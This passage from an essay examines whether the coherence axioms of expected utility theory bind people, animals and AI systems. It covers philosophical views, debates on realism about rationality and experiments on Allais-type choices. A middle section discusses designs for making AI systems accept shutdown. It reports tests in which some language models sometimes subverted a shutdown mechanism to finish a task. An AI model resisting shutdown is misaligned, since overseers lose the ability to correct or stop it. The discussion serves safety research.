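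People present the opposite difficulty, because we understand them even though they are incoherent. A friend may light another cigarette while insisting that she ought to stop smoking. Davidson allowed for such lapses, but thought they make sense only against a background of attitudes that mostly fit together. He is probably right, but this condition is much weaker than the four axioms. We can understand a friend without assuming that she can rank the egg against the album, or that she satisfies independence in Allais's problem.

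Coherence may also lose its status as a norm if it is part of the meaning of "preference", because a rule that nobody can break can't guide anyone. Korsgaard makes a similar complaint about accounts of practical reason in the tradition of David Hume.

### Reflecting on one's reasons

Korsgaard holds that norms apply to beings that can question what moves them. In *The Activity of Reason*, she defends the thesis that the human mind is active in a way that other animals' minds are not, and that this activity is the essence of rationality. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, she says that people can evaluate the grounds on which they are about to act and change their conduct accordingly. Kohler (2021) explains that she distinguishes this from intelligence, the capacity to form new connections through learning. An intelligent animal can choose between hiding places, but it has no control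 over what makes a hiding place worth choosing.

This view is attractive because it explains why criticism makes sense. If we tell a woman that her preferences are circular, she can consider whether this matters and revise them, which a toaster cannot do. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call a toaster arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms apply to her and she breaks them.

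It is much harder to decide which animals and machines belong with the toaster. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle that looks around a waterhole, sees no predators and takes it to be safe. When it hears a rustle in the bushes, it changes its mind and runs. It has responded to evidence without needing to think about whether the evidence is good. They call this unreflective responsiveness and consider it well within the reach of many animals. They argue that some species can also respond reflectively, by taking account of signs that their evidence is unreliable. Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that if animals come up with new means to their ends by reasoning, they are likely to be self-conscious. So one could accept much of Korsgaard's account of norms and still disagree with where she draws the line.

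Hofweber and colleagues ask what a language model's internal states are for. A false belief is defective because it is false. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective in this way, even if you can't cook. The internal states of a model trained only to continue text are more like imagining. They may represent the world, but their function is to predict text, and an inaccurate picture of the world would serve that function well if it predicted the text better. The text itself is full of contradictions, so a model that learns it faithfully need not be consistent.

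Models usually get further training from people who rate their answers, and the raters may reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can give a model's internal states the function of being true, which would make them beliefs. A norm of consistency then applies, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. They acknowledge the objection that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. But human senses also connect people with how things appear, and we still count human beliefs as aiming at truth.

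This argument doesn't carry over easily to preferences. Beliefs should be consistent because they are meant to match a world that contains no contradictions. It is unclear what a preference for onion pizza over pineapple pizza should match, unless pizzas have some value independent of what anyone prefers. A norm of consistent belief could therefore apply to a language model even if a norm of transitive preference doesn't.

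### Standards that depend on a system's job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is the wrong general standard for AI. They raise problems with money pumps and limited computation, but their most fundamental complaint is that the theory covers how agents should satisfy their preferences, not which preferences are acceptable. It can't be used to decide how to value animal lives, or when to sacrifice equality for efficiency. They would hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects should negotiate. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should be a good assistant.

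Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps people to make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting somebody, and refuse to help if that fails. They observe that current training already works roughly like this, although it is usually described in terms of human preferences. Raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it.

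Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still give expected utility a role. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a single utility function can represent what they want. Adding up rewards across different tasks can cause problems, however. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 5 for planning a holiday and only 2 for completing a tax return. If it maximises its total reward, it has an incentive to steer users towards holidays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it complete preferences within any fixed schedule of tasks but none between schedules. It would then try to do each task well without preferring one task to another.

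They adapted this idea from a proposal by Thornley for making AI systems accept being switched off. For example, a coffee-making robot prefers making five cups to making four if it will shut down at noon either way. But it has a preferential gap between five cups with a shutdown at noon and eight cups with a shutdown at six, meaning that it prefers neither. Adding a cup to either option would break a tie if the robot were indifferent, but it doesn't close a preferential gap, so the robot still has no reason to interfere with the switch. The design deliberately violates completeness so that the robot neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

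*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) starts from a game in which a robot can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10 to her. Acting is worth −2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, deferring is worth 3, because she will allow the plan only when it is good. Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 6, but expects her to block it by mistake 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth only 5.4, so the robot acts without asking. It will defer to someone who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

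A person with incomplete preferences may choose differently on different days when she has to choose despite a preferential gap. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that she is unreliable and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon therefore want robots to allow for the possibility that a person has no preference between two options.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also propose abandoning continuity for shutdown instructions. If obeying an instruction is worth 100 to a robot, a task worth 200 can outweigh it. As they note, this concern has some experimental support. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Their remedy is a lexicographic ordering, which compares options first by whether the robot obeys and considers the task only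 to break ties. No task can then be valuable enough to justify disobedience. Preferences with such infinitely large differences are called "non-Archimedean".

If the robot ranked lotteries in the same way, it would abandon an entire task for a one-in-a-trillion improvement in its chance of obeying. Almost any action might change that chance slightly, so ties would be rare and the robot might never do anything useful. Its designers would have to choose a threshold below which it ignores differences.

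These proposals show that a capable designer can have good reasons to reject an axiom, but not that the resulting system has any reason of its own to meet its designers' standard. A robot should be a good assistant in the same sense that a toaster should brown bread evenly. Hofweber and colleagues call this the deflationary sense of "rational", in which the word expresses approval of a system that works properly. Some roles are also bad, and a machine can't be faulted because it would make a poor assistant to a torturer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on public negotiation to rule out such roles, so the standard gets its authority from the people who agree to it.

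### A thermostat, a honeybee, a person and a language model

| Source of the norm | Thermostat | Honeybee | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own ends | Applies only if it has ends | Applies if it has preferences | Applies | Applies if it has preferences |
| Being interpretable as an agent | Qualifies trivially | Qualifies if beliefs and desires help to predict it | Qualifies despite lapses | Qualifies if beliefs and desires help to predict it |
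| The capacity to reflect | Does not apply | Does not apply, for Korsgaard | Applies | Unsettled |
| The role | Keep the room comfortable | None that anyone gave it | Varies, as between parent and employee | Be a good assistant |

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, it leaves the heating on if the room has been cold and off if the room has been warm. This stops the boiler from constantly switching on and off, though it will seem inconsistent to anyone who considers only the current temperature. An interpreter can attribute to it a desire to avoid switching, and an engineer will say that it works, but nobody has a reason to criticise the thermostat itself.

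The four views differ more sharply about the honeybee. A bee might fly past clover to reach lavender, past lavender to reach thyme, and past thyme to reach clover, losing energy each time. If the bee has preferences, it is frustrating its own ends. Davidson would suspect that we had misdescribed the flowers and would look for something else the bee was responding to. For Korsgaard, the bee may be intelligent enough to learn where the nectar is, but it can't ask whether nectar is worth having, so it isn't irrational. Nobody designed the bee for a job, so the nearest thing it has to a role is whatever natural selection favoured, which is the standard of biological rationality.

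The same behaviour in a language model can be a fault on one view and a virtue on another. Suppose a user who can't decide between becoming a nurse or a teacher asks a chatbot which is better, and the chatbot declines to rank them. An agent with complete preferences would rank one above the other or be exactly indifferent. A good assistant would explain the differences and leave the decision to the user. Whether Korsgaard's standard applies depends on whether the chatbot's written weighing of reasons affects what it recommends, and only an investigation of the chatbot can establish that.

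Philosophical argument can show that the axioms don't get their authority from the theorems, and that completeness has a weaker claim to authority than transitivity. It can also show which further facts we need. We already know most of these facts for the thermostat and the person. Even the usefulness of coherence is one of them, as Broome's quirky worlds illustrate, and it may differ between people and bees.

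Testing whether a language model's confidence is coherent first requires a definition of that confidence. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's confidence in a claim as the probability that it answers affirmatively when asked whether the claim is true, divided by the combined probability of affirmative and negative answers. If an affirmative answer has probability 0.6 and a negative answer 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies, the model's confidence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A coherent model should then have a confidence of 0.25 in the claim's negation. Experiments can test whether it does, but the definition no longer works if the model has learned to lie.

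## Whether one simple theory covers all intelligence

Broome's quirky worlds suggest that the authority of coherence depends on the agent and its surroundings, which may seem to rule out a single theory for every agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that the coherence theorems are facts, which hold whether or not anyone has a reason to act on them. Since 2018, writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where many AI safety researchers publish, have argued about how widely these facts apply. Some expect a neat mathematical theory that covers people, machines and minds nobody has built yet, while others expect many partial theories with plenty of exceptions, as in biology.

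### The shortest path through a maze

Yudkowsky's essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) uses the example of a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, even if no walker can find it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to follow the left-hand rule of always keeping her left hand on the wall. This gets her out as long as a continuous wall joins the entrance to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path, she may be wiser to turn left, because breaking the rule once could leave her circling an isolated block of walls forever.

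Toolbox-thinking means collecting methods, such as the left-hand rule for mazes, and choosing one to suit the situation. Law-thinking means reasoning about what is optimal, even if nobody can achieve it. Yudkowsky uses the distinction between normative and prescriptive claims, but he also suggests treating the laws as descriptions. For example, a path can be the shortest even if it isn't the best one to take. Someone in a wheelchair should avoid it if it has stairs, and someone with a bicycle might reach the exit sooner by riding around the outside.

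The writer David Chapman doubts that there is any ultimate criterion for judging thoughts and actions correct or optimal. In a Twitter exchange that Yudkowsky reproduces, Chapman described rationalists as believing in "one weird trick" that guarantees an optimal result. Julia Galef replied that this was inaccurate. She thinks one standard is correct in theory, and although no single rule can approximate it in practice, people can look for tricks that bring them closer. Chapman answered that rationality is just "a bag of tricks" that suit different situations. He hadn't come across the distinction between normative and prescriptive before and thought it might be the key. He suggested that the real disagreement might be about whether a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle, is good to have.

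Engineers use one such standard, an ideal engine called the Carnot cycle, from which physicists derive the limit on how much heat an engine can turn into work. For an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin the limit is half, and no real engine reaches it. If an engine converts 30%, its designers know that they can gain at most another 20 percentage points. Yudkowsky notes that they can also use the theory to decide where to look for gains, such as heat escaping from the combustion chamber. He imagines a toolbox thinker replying that people inevitably confuse the ideal with whatever method they already use. For example, a trader might assume that mortgage-backed securities behave independently because the maths is neater, prove that the safest ones will almost never default, and ruin the firm. Yudkowsky accepts that some people do this, but not that everyone does.

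The comparison with engines is good, but it depends on having something to measure. Engineers can measure heat and work, but we can't measure how far an agent falls short of its best choice without knowing its utilities, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal these. Yudkowsky's law is also less secure than Carnot's. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* treats it as universally true that incoherent behaviour amounts to a dominated strategy, but Thornley's policy seems to let an agent with preferential gaps avoid such strategies.

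Yudkowsky adds that if we admit one path can be shorter than another, it is hard to deny that some path is shortest. That is true of a maze, where only finitely many routes avoid going in circles. But there is no largest whole number, even though some are larger than others, so minds could differ in intelligence without there being a perfect intelligence.

### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the disputed attitude a name, "realism about rationality", according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. Ngo compared intelligence with two other useful concepts. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits. Such an equation would have to take in the whole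 organism, its genes and its environment. A realist thinks that intelligence is more like momentum, and Ngo listed the ideas that this makes seem natural:

- A simple but powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal decision theory.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will very likely be an "agent".
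- Turing machines (idealised computers) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something) are fundamental to the theory of knowledge.
- Evidence determines an objectively correct degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. It implies that ideal reasoners who share a prior and know each other's opinions cannot disagree.
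- Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics.
- We can roughly define what humanity wants as the result of an idealised process of reflection, and morally arbitrary details wouldn't much affect that result.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even for someone who is good at avoiding money pumps and can't see any other way they would do harm.

Ngo excluded AIXI because he doesn't count brute-force approaches as simple and powerful descriptions of intelligence, just as he doesn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. He also didn't claim that every idea on the list was false. The ideas are separate enough that someone could believe in an ideal decision theory and still think that Aumann's theorem has little bearing on ordinary disagreements.

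Ngo doubted that one simple theory covers all intelligence, mainly because human brains, animal brains and artificial neural networks are all messy. One objection is that people's messy brains can do mathematics and physics, which they didn't evolve to do, so something general and simple may be behind them. Ngo replied that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, but this doesn't make fitness any easier to write down.

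The essay grew out of an argument about morality. Ngo was willing to accept some contradictions in his moral views, and a friend compared this to accepting that 51 (3 × 17) is prime because it feels prime. Ngo thought moral views were more like tastes in food. The friend predicted that if Ngo became vastly more intelligent, the contradictions would break his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be made of loosely connected parts, and that there may be no single right way to make a person more intelligent.

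By 2020, Ngo preferred to summarise the dispute as being about how much the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence tells us about the AGIs whose behaviour worries us. He accepted the concept of fitness but thought that "perfect fitness" made no sense. Einstein learned a lot by imagining extreme speeds, but probably nobody would have discovered evolution by imagining an animal with infinitely many young. Ngo's new summary is better because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether rationality is "real". AIXI's dependence on its prior gives some support to his scepticism.

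### Useful theories of messy things

Ngo's critics included people whose research he was questioning. One was Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which studied the mathematics of idealised agents. Demski called the essay a straw man. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and he still wanted a theory of it. Biologists can't write down a sparrow's fitness function, but natural selection explains a great deal about sparrows, and the theory of kin selection builds on the concept of fitness. Demski thought the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present, would have contrasted better with momentum.

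Demski also denied that the research was mainly about perfect reasoners. Logical induction, for example, is an attempt to adapt the ideal to reasoners with limited computation. Ngo was unconvinced because, if the ideal is incoherent, a more realistic version of it may not be much use either.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that scientists often build good mathematical models from fuzzy concepts such as "atom" and "demand". Kosoy expected a theory of intelligence to help AI engineers as complexity theory helps programmers. Programmers can use complexity theory to learn that a problem is unlikely to have a fast general solution and that they should look for special cases, although the theory doesn't give them the best program. Another commenter objected that algorithms get more complicated as they get better. For example, the methods that multiply very large matrices in fewer steps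 than the simple schoolbook method are much more intricate. Both points can be true, because a simple theory might describe what agents can achieve even if every agent that comes close to achieving it has a complicated internal structure.

Rohin Shah raised a more practical doubt, about whether the theory would help to make AI safe. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about logic gates, because the theory of logic gates is so precise that it almost never fails. Engineers can therefore build layer upon layer until they have a search engine. Shah claimed, with weak confidence, that an imprecise theory supports only one such layer, and that real AGI would be at least two layers above anything MIRI produced. *Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes this objection from Ngo's, which was that there might be no precise theory to find.

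Daniel Filan did accept a form of realism and expected a theory of limited reasoners to be about as neat as electromagnetism, though AIXI's dependence on a programming language troubled him. As counterexamples to Shah, he gave theories of management and of liberal government, which are very imprecise but which people have used to build better companies and countries. Shah replied that companies and governments are only one layer above those theories. The exchange shows that layers are hard to count, and Shah's objection would be stronger if he had a way to count them.

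### Ngo's change of mind

In another exchange from the original debate, a commenter called Villiam imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in circles and the other saying that nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors are the ones who work out how planets move. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe with equations, and that people trying to find out what makes a startup succeed, or what makes people happy, would do better to experiment.

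Ngo has since written, in a comment from around September 2025 on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), that his view had changed dramatically over the last few years and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gives part of the reason in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he says that the principles of agency are "scale-free". He sees similar patterns in the parts of a single mind, people, companies and countries, and expects one theory to cover them all.

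But the theory Ngo hopes for isn't expected-utility maximisation. He objects that it separates beliefs from goals, although agents use the same concepts for both, and that it explains little about agents that learn habits by trial and error before they understand why the habits work. It also handles groups badly. Suppose two people who each want as much cake as possible combine into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If the first person's utility has a weight of 0.6 and the second's has 0.4, the first person gets every cake. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent between all the ways of dividing the cakes, including giving them all to one person. It can't prefer a fair coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes, because that would violate the independence axiom.

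Ngo prefers to model an agent as a coalition whose members follow a procedure that none of them has an incentive to cheat, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. Such a coalition may reject independence for the sake of fairness, and majority voting can make its preferences circular, as with the board of directors, so his change of mind gives little support to the four axioms. He also argues mostly by analogy and describes his ideas as half-formed. One critic replied that a scale-free theory might explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since natural selection acts on the colony as a whole, but would not explain how millions of people manage to run a country.

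### Agents as maximisers and as predictors

Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians gives two general descriptions of an agent. In both, the agent has a model of which states of the world produce which observations and how its actions change those states. In the first, more familiar description, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility. Levine considers this description's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback.

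The second description comes from neuroscience and treats the agent as an active predictor. It restricts the agent to beliefs simple enough to handle, and the agent adopts the one closest to the belief that Bayes's rule would give. Without this restriction, the two descriptions agree about beliefs. The agent's goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. Its surprise at an observation x, measured against this goal, is −log g(x). For example, an animal whose goal puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and looks for warmth.

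The agent chooses the plan with the lowest score, which is its expected surprise minus the information it expects to gain about the state of the world. Suppose a traveller on her last evening in a town can return to a café where she will certainly get pasta, or try a new one that is equally likely to serve only curry or only noodles. Her goal distribution gives pasta 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

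| | Expected surprise | Expected information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual café | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| New café | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

On her last evening, the active predictor tries the new café, while a utility maximiser with log g as its utility goes back to the usual one, because nothing learned that evening will be useful later. AIXI likewise explores only when it has time left to benefit. The active predictor values information directly, which substitutes for planning far ahead and takes less computation. Without the information term, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising the expected value of log g, and we can write any bounded utility over observations in this form.

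Neuroscientists call this approach active inference. Jan Kulveit says in AXRP's episode *32* (2024) that its supporters claim, roughly, to have a very general theory of agency in living systems, and Kulveit has applied it to language models too. Economists and neuroscientists arrived at similar mathematics from different directions, but this overlap is weak evidence for realism because both descriptions are very flexible. If we can choose the goal distribution after watching the agent, we can make a great deal of behaviour look like active inference, much as we could find a utility function for a rock.

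### Evidence that could decide it

Altair works on the mathematics of agency and finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his current work, partly because the powerful agents he is concerned about don't exist yet. An anonymous commenter replied that people and language models do exist, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about AGI. Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but doesn't have one after more than three years of work. That is a reasonable position for a researcher, but until such a theory exists, realism rests on an expectation about what researchers will find.

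The crux in Ngo's 2020 summary is easier to test. If the limit of high intelligence is informative about real agents, then agents should fit the theory better as they become more capable, including on problems unlike those they trained on. Systems with very different designs should also become more alike. If Ngo's earlier view is right, agents could keep becoming more capable while breaking the axioms in different ways. A fair test would require researchers to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same, because otherwise any behaviour would fit the theory.

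Some theorems already connect the limit with agents that fall short of it. Levine describes one by Richens and Everitt about agents that make nearly optimal choices even after someone changes how their environment works. Suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as possible with one of two treatments. The first works only on people with a certain gene, and the second only on people without it. We gradually raise the share of patients with the gene. If the agent switches to the first treatment at 25%, its choices imply that the first treatment works three times as often on patients with the gene as the second does on patients without it. By repeating this procedure, an observer can recover an approximate model of cause and effect from the agent's choices. For nearly optimal agents, the model's error is at most roughly proportional to how far their choices fall short of optimal. The theorem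 does not apply to a thermostat, which would keep cooling a cold room if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

Realists need this kind of result because it applies to imperfect agents and puts a limit on the error. But it assumes that we already know what the agent wants, and it doesn't show that the agent contains any such model.

The best example of a successful prediction in the discussion of Altair's post came from Cole Wyeth, who has written with Hutter about AIXI's failures. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from a distribution like Solomonoff's without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. Wyeth calls the connection very loose. The result also concerns only how the models predict, so they could predict these sequences well and still have circular preferences.

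## Experiments on people's choices

Since the early 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested whether people follow the axioms of expected utility theory, usually by asking them to choose between gambles. People break the axioms often and in predictable ways, so the theory does not describe their choices exactly. It could still be a good ideal, so some experimenters have asked people what they think of the axioms and of their own choices that violate them.

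### A million dollars for certain

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage. In the best-known version of his problem, you first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and you get nothing if you lose. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice, and many of them take the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

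No utility function fits both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of u. Taking the sure million means that

1 > 0.89 + 0.10u, so u < 1.1.

Going for the $5 million in the other pair means that

0.10u > 0.11, so u > 1.1.

The conflict is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
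|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose, so by the independence axiom they should make no difference. Without them, the two pairs are identical. Savage made the conflicting choices at first, but changed his mind after setting out the options like this. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) starts by quoting the 1954 passage in which he wrote, "I have corrected an error".

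Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who gambles and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas in the other pair she would probably have won nothing anyway. If we count winning nothing after turning down a sure million as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, her choices don't conflict. Under Broome's rule for describing outcomes, this defence works only if regret makes it rational to prefer simply winning nothing.

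Heukelom (2014) argues in *A history of the Allais paradox* that Allais and Savage also disagreed about what an axiom is. Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage treated the axioms as generalised characterisations. Collecting more data on people's choices was therefore unlikely to settle their dispute.

Daniel Ellsberg devised a similar problem for Savage's account of belief. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests that they think it is more likely. They seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* starts from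 the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks that we can measure with probabilities and uncertainties that we can't. Savage's theory doesn't allow for this distinction, because it represents all uncertainty by probabilities.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) uses both problems to clarify what the axioms imply rather than to dismiss them. This is sensible, because a conflict between an axiom and a choice doesn't by itself show whether to reject the axiom or the choice.

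### Prospect theory and its replications

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a series of such conflicts. In one problem, 80% of 95 people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This breaks independence, because dividing the chances by four mixes each option with a 75% chance of nothing. The pattern also reversed for losses. 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average.

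Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices with prospect theory. In the theory's simplest form, a person values a chance p of winning or losing an amount x at π(p) · v(x). The function v assigns values to gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now, and losses count for more than equal gains. The function π turns probabilities into weights, which are higher than the actual probability when it is small and lower when it is large.

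Suppose someone values 3,000 at 1 and 4,000 at 1.3. She gives certainty a weight of 1, an 80% chance 0.6, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26. She then prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, by 1 to 0.78, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, by 0.34 to 0.29. If she used the actual probabilities as weights, she would choose the chance of 4,000 both times.

Between 64 and 141 people answered each of the original problems. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. When they combined the countries, 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems came out as they had in 1979. Within single countries, 89% of the comparisons did. But for individual problems, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals. The reversal for losses replicated least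 reliably, in 73% of tests across problems and countries.

Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices that Ruggeri and colleagues examined, while expected utility theory could account for about 44%. This comparison favours prospect theory, which permits everything that expected utility theory permits and more. Kahneman and Tversky had also chosen the problems to expose expected utility theory's failures, so the gap may be much smaller in everyday choices.

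A pattern that holds for a group may not hold for most of its members. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people most often made five pairs of choices that only prospect theory could explain. In an earlier replication by Philip Millroth and colleagues, where nearly three-quarters of the participants had low numeracy, the most common number was two. In 2022, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on the Allais paradox and called it fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, as they were in Paris.

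### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues measured how consistent people's choices were instead of looking for particular violations. More than 1,000 adults from a Dutch household panel each divided 25 budgets between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out. The price of putting money in each account varied, so the budgets crossed and people could contradict themselves. The average CCEI, which measures how nearly someone's purchases fit a single utility function, was 0.88. This means that shrinking the budgets by about 12% would have removed a typical participant's contradictions.

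People with more education and higher incomes were more consistent, and older people were less so. People whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even compared with people who had similar incomes, education and families. This bears on a complaint reported in *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) that there is little evidence that people's incoherence harms them. But the correlation doesn't show that consistency makes people richer. People who take care over an experiment may also take care over their savings, and wealthier people may have more practice at dividing money between investments.

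People can also make silly choices and still get a high score. Someone who always puts everything into the same account scores a perfect 1, even when her budget would buy twice as much in the other, equally likely account. Choi and colleagues therefore also tested for this kind of mistake.

### Do people want to follow the axioms?

To connect such experiments with norms, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed explaining to people how their choices break an axiom, then seeing whether they want to change those choices. If they do, the choices were irrational by their own standards; if not, the axiom may not be a good standard for them.

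In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's choices in Allais's problem, using 29 people and imaginary money. People who had broken the independence axiom read an argument for following it, and people who had followed it read an argument for Allais's choices. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, cite later experiments with real payments that confirmed this result. In one of them, 60 of 147 participants broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 participants who read it, and Allais's persuaded 31 of the 87 who read his. Before participants read the arguments, violations were about equally common in both directions. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 were in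 the direction that Allais defended, so the arguments seem to have removed violations that nobody defends and encouraged the ones that Allais did.

Nielsen and Rehbeck reached a conclusion closer to Savage's by a different method. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, general rules for choosing between lotteries, drawn as diagrams with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choices themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each of six standard axioms. Only about 10% accepted deliberately bad rules, such as choosing C over A when you prefer A to B and B to C.

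The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. People who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When someone's choices broke an axiom she had accepted, she saw the axiom and the choices together and could change either, both or neither. The results varied a lot between axioms:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
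|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a rejected option shouldn't change the choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with better chances of high prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(The remaining participants did some mixture of these things.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as people correcting mistakes. Much of the apparent disagreement with Slovic and Tversky arises because that figure combines results for several axioms. Slovic and Tversky tested only independence, and in most of the newer experiment's conflicts with that axiom, people didn't change their choices to fit it.

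The two methods also differed in how they could sway participants. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented a general rule about coloured circles, which looks harmless, and offered no argument for breaking it. Slovic and Tversky showed people the actual prizes and gave them a reason to make Allais's choices. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had approved the rule themselves, so they had less reason to feel that an expert was reprimanding them.

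Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, and its results cast some doubt on their interpretation. When participants' choices broke independence after they had accepted it, they changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases. The rate was also 31% for the opposite of independence, one of the deliberately bad rules. Online participants tend to be less attentive, but some of these changes probably reflect a willingness to follow whatever rule they are shown. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the one about removing a rejected option. Their replication with 451 people tested only the axiom about removing a rejected option.

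Herweg and colleagues changed the design to give people more reason to break the axioms. They left out the bad rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and used lotteries like these:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 only a 58% chance. Someone might still choose Lottery 2 to avoid the outcome in the last column, where Lottery 1 would leave her with nothing and she would know that she could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes a third as large, 42% of 90 people chose Lottery 2.

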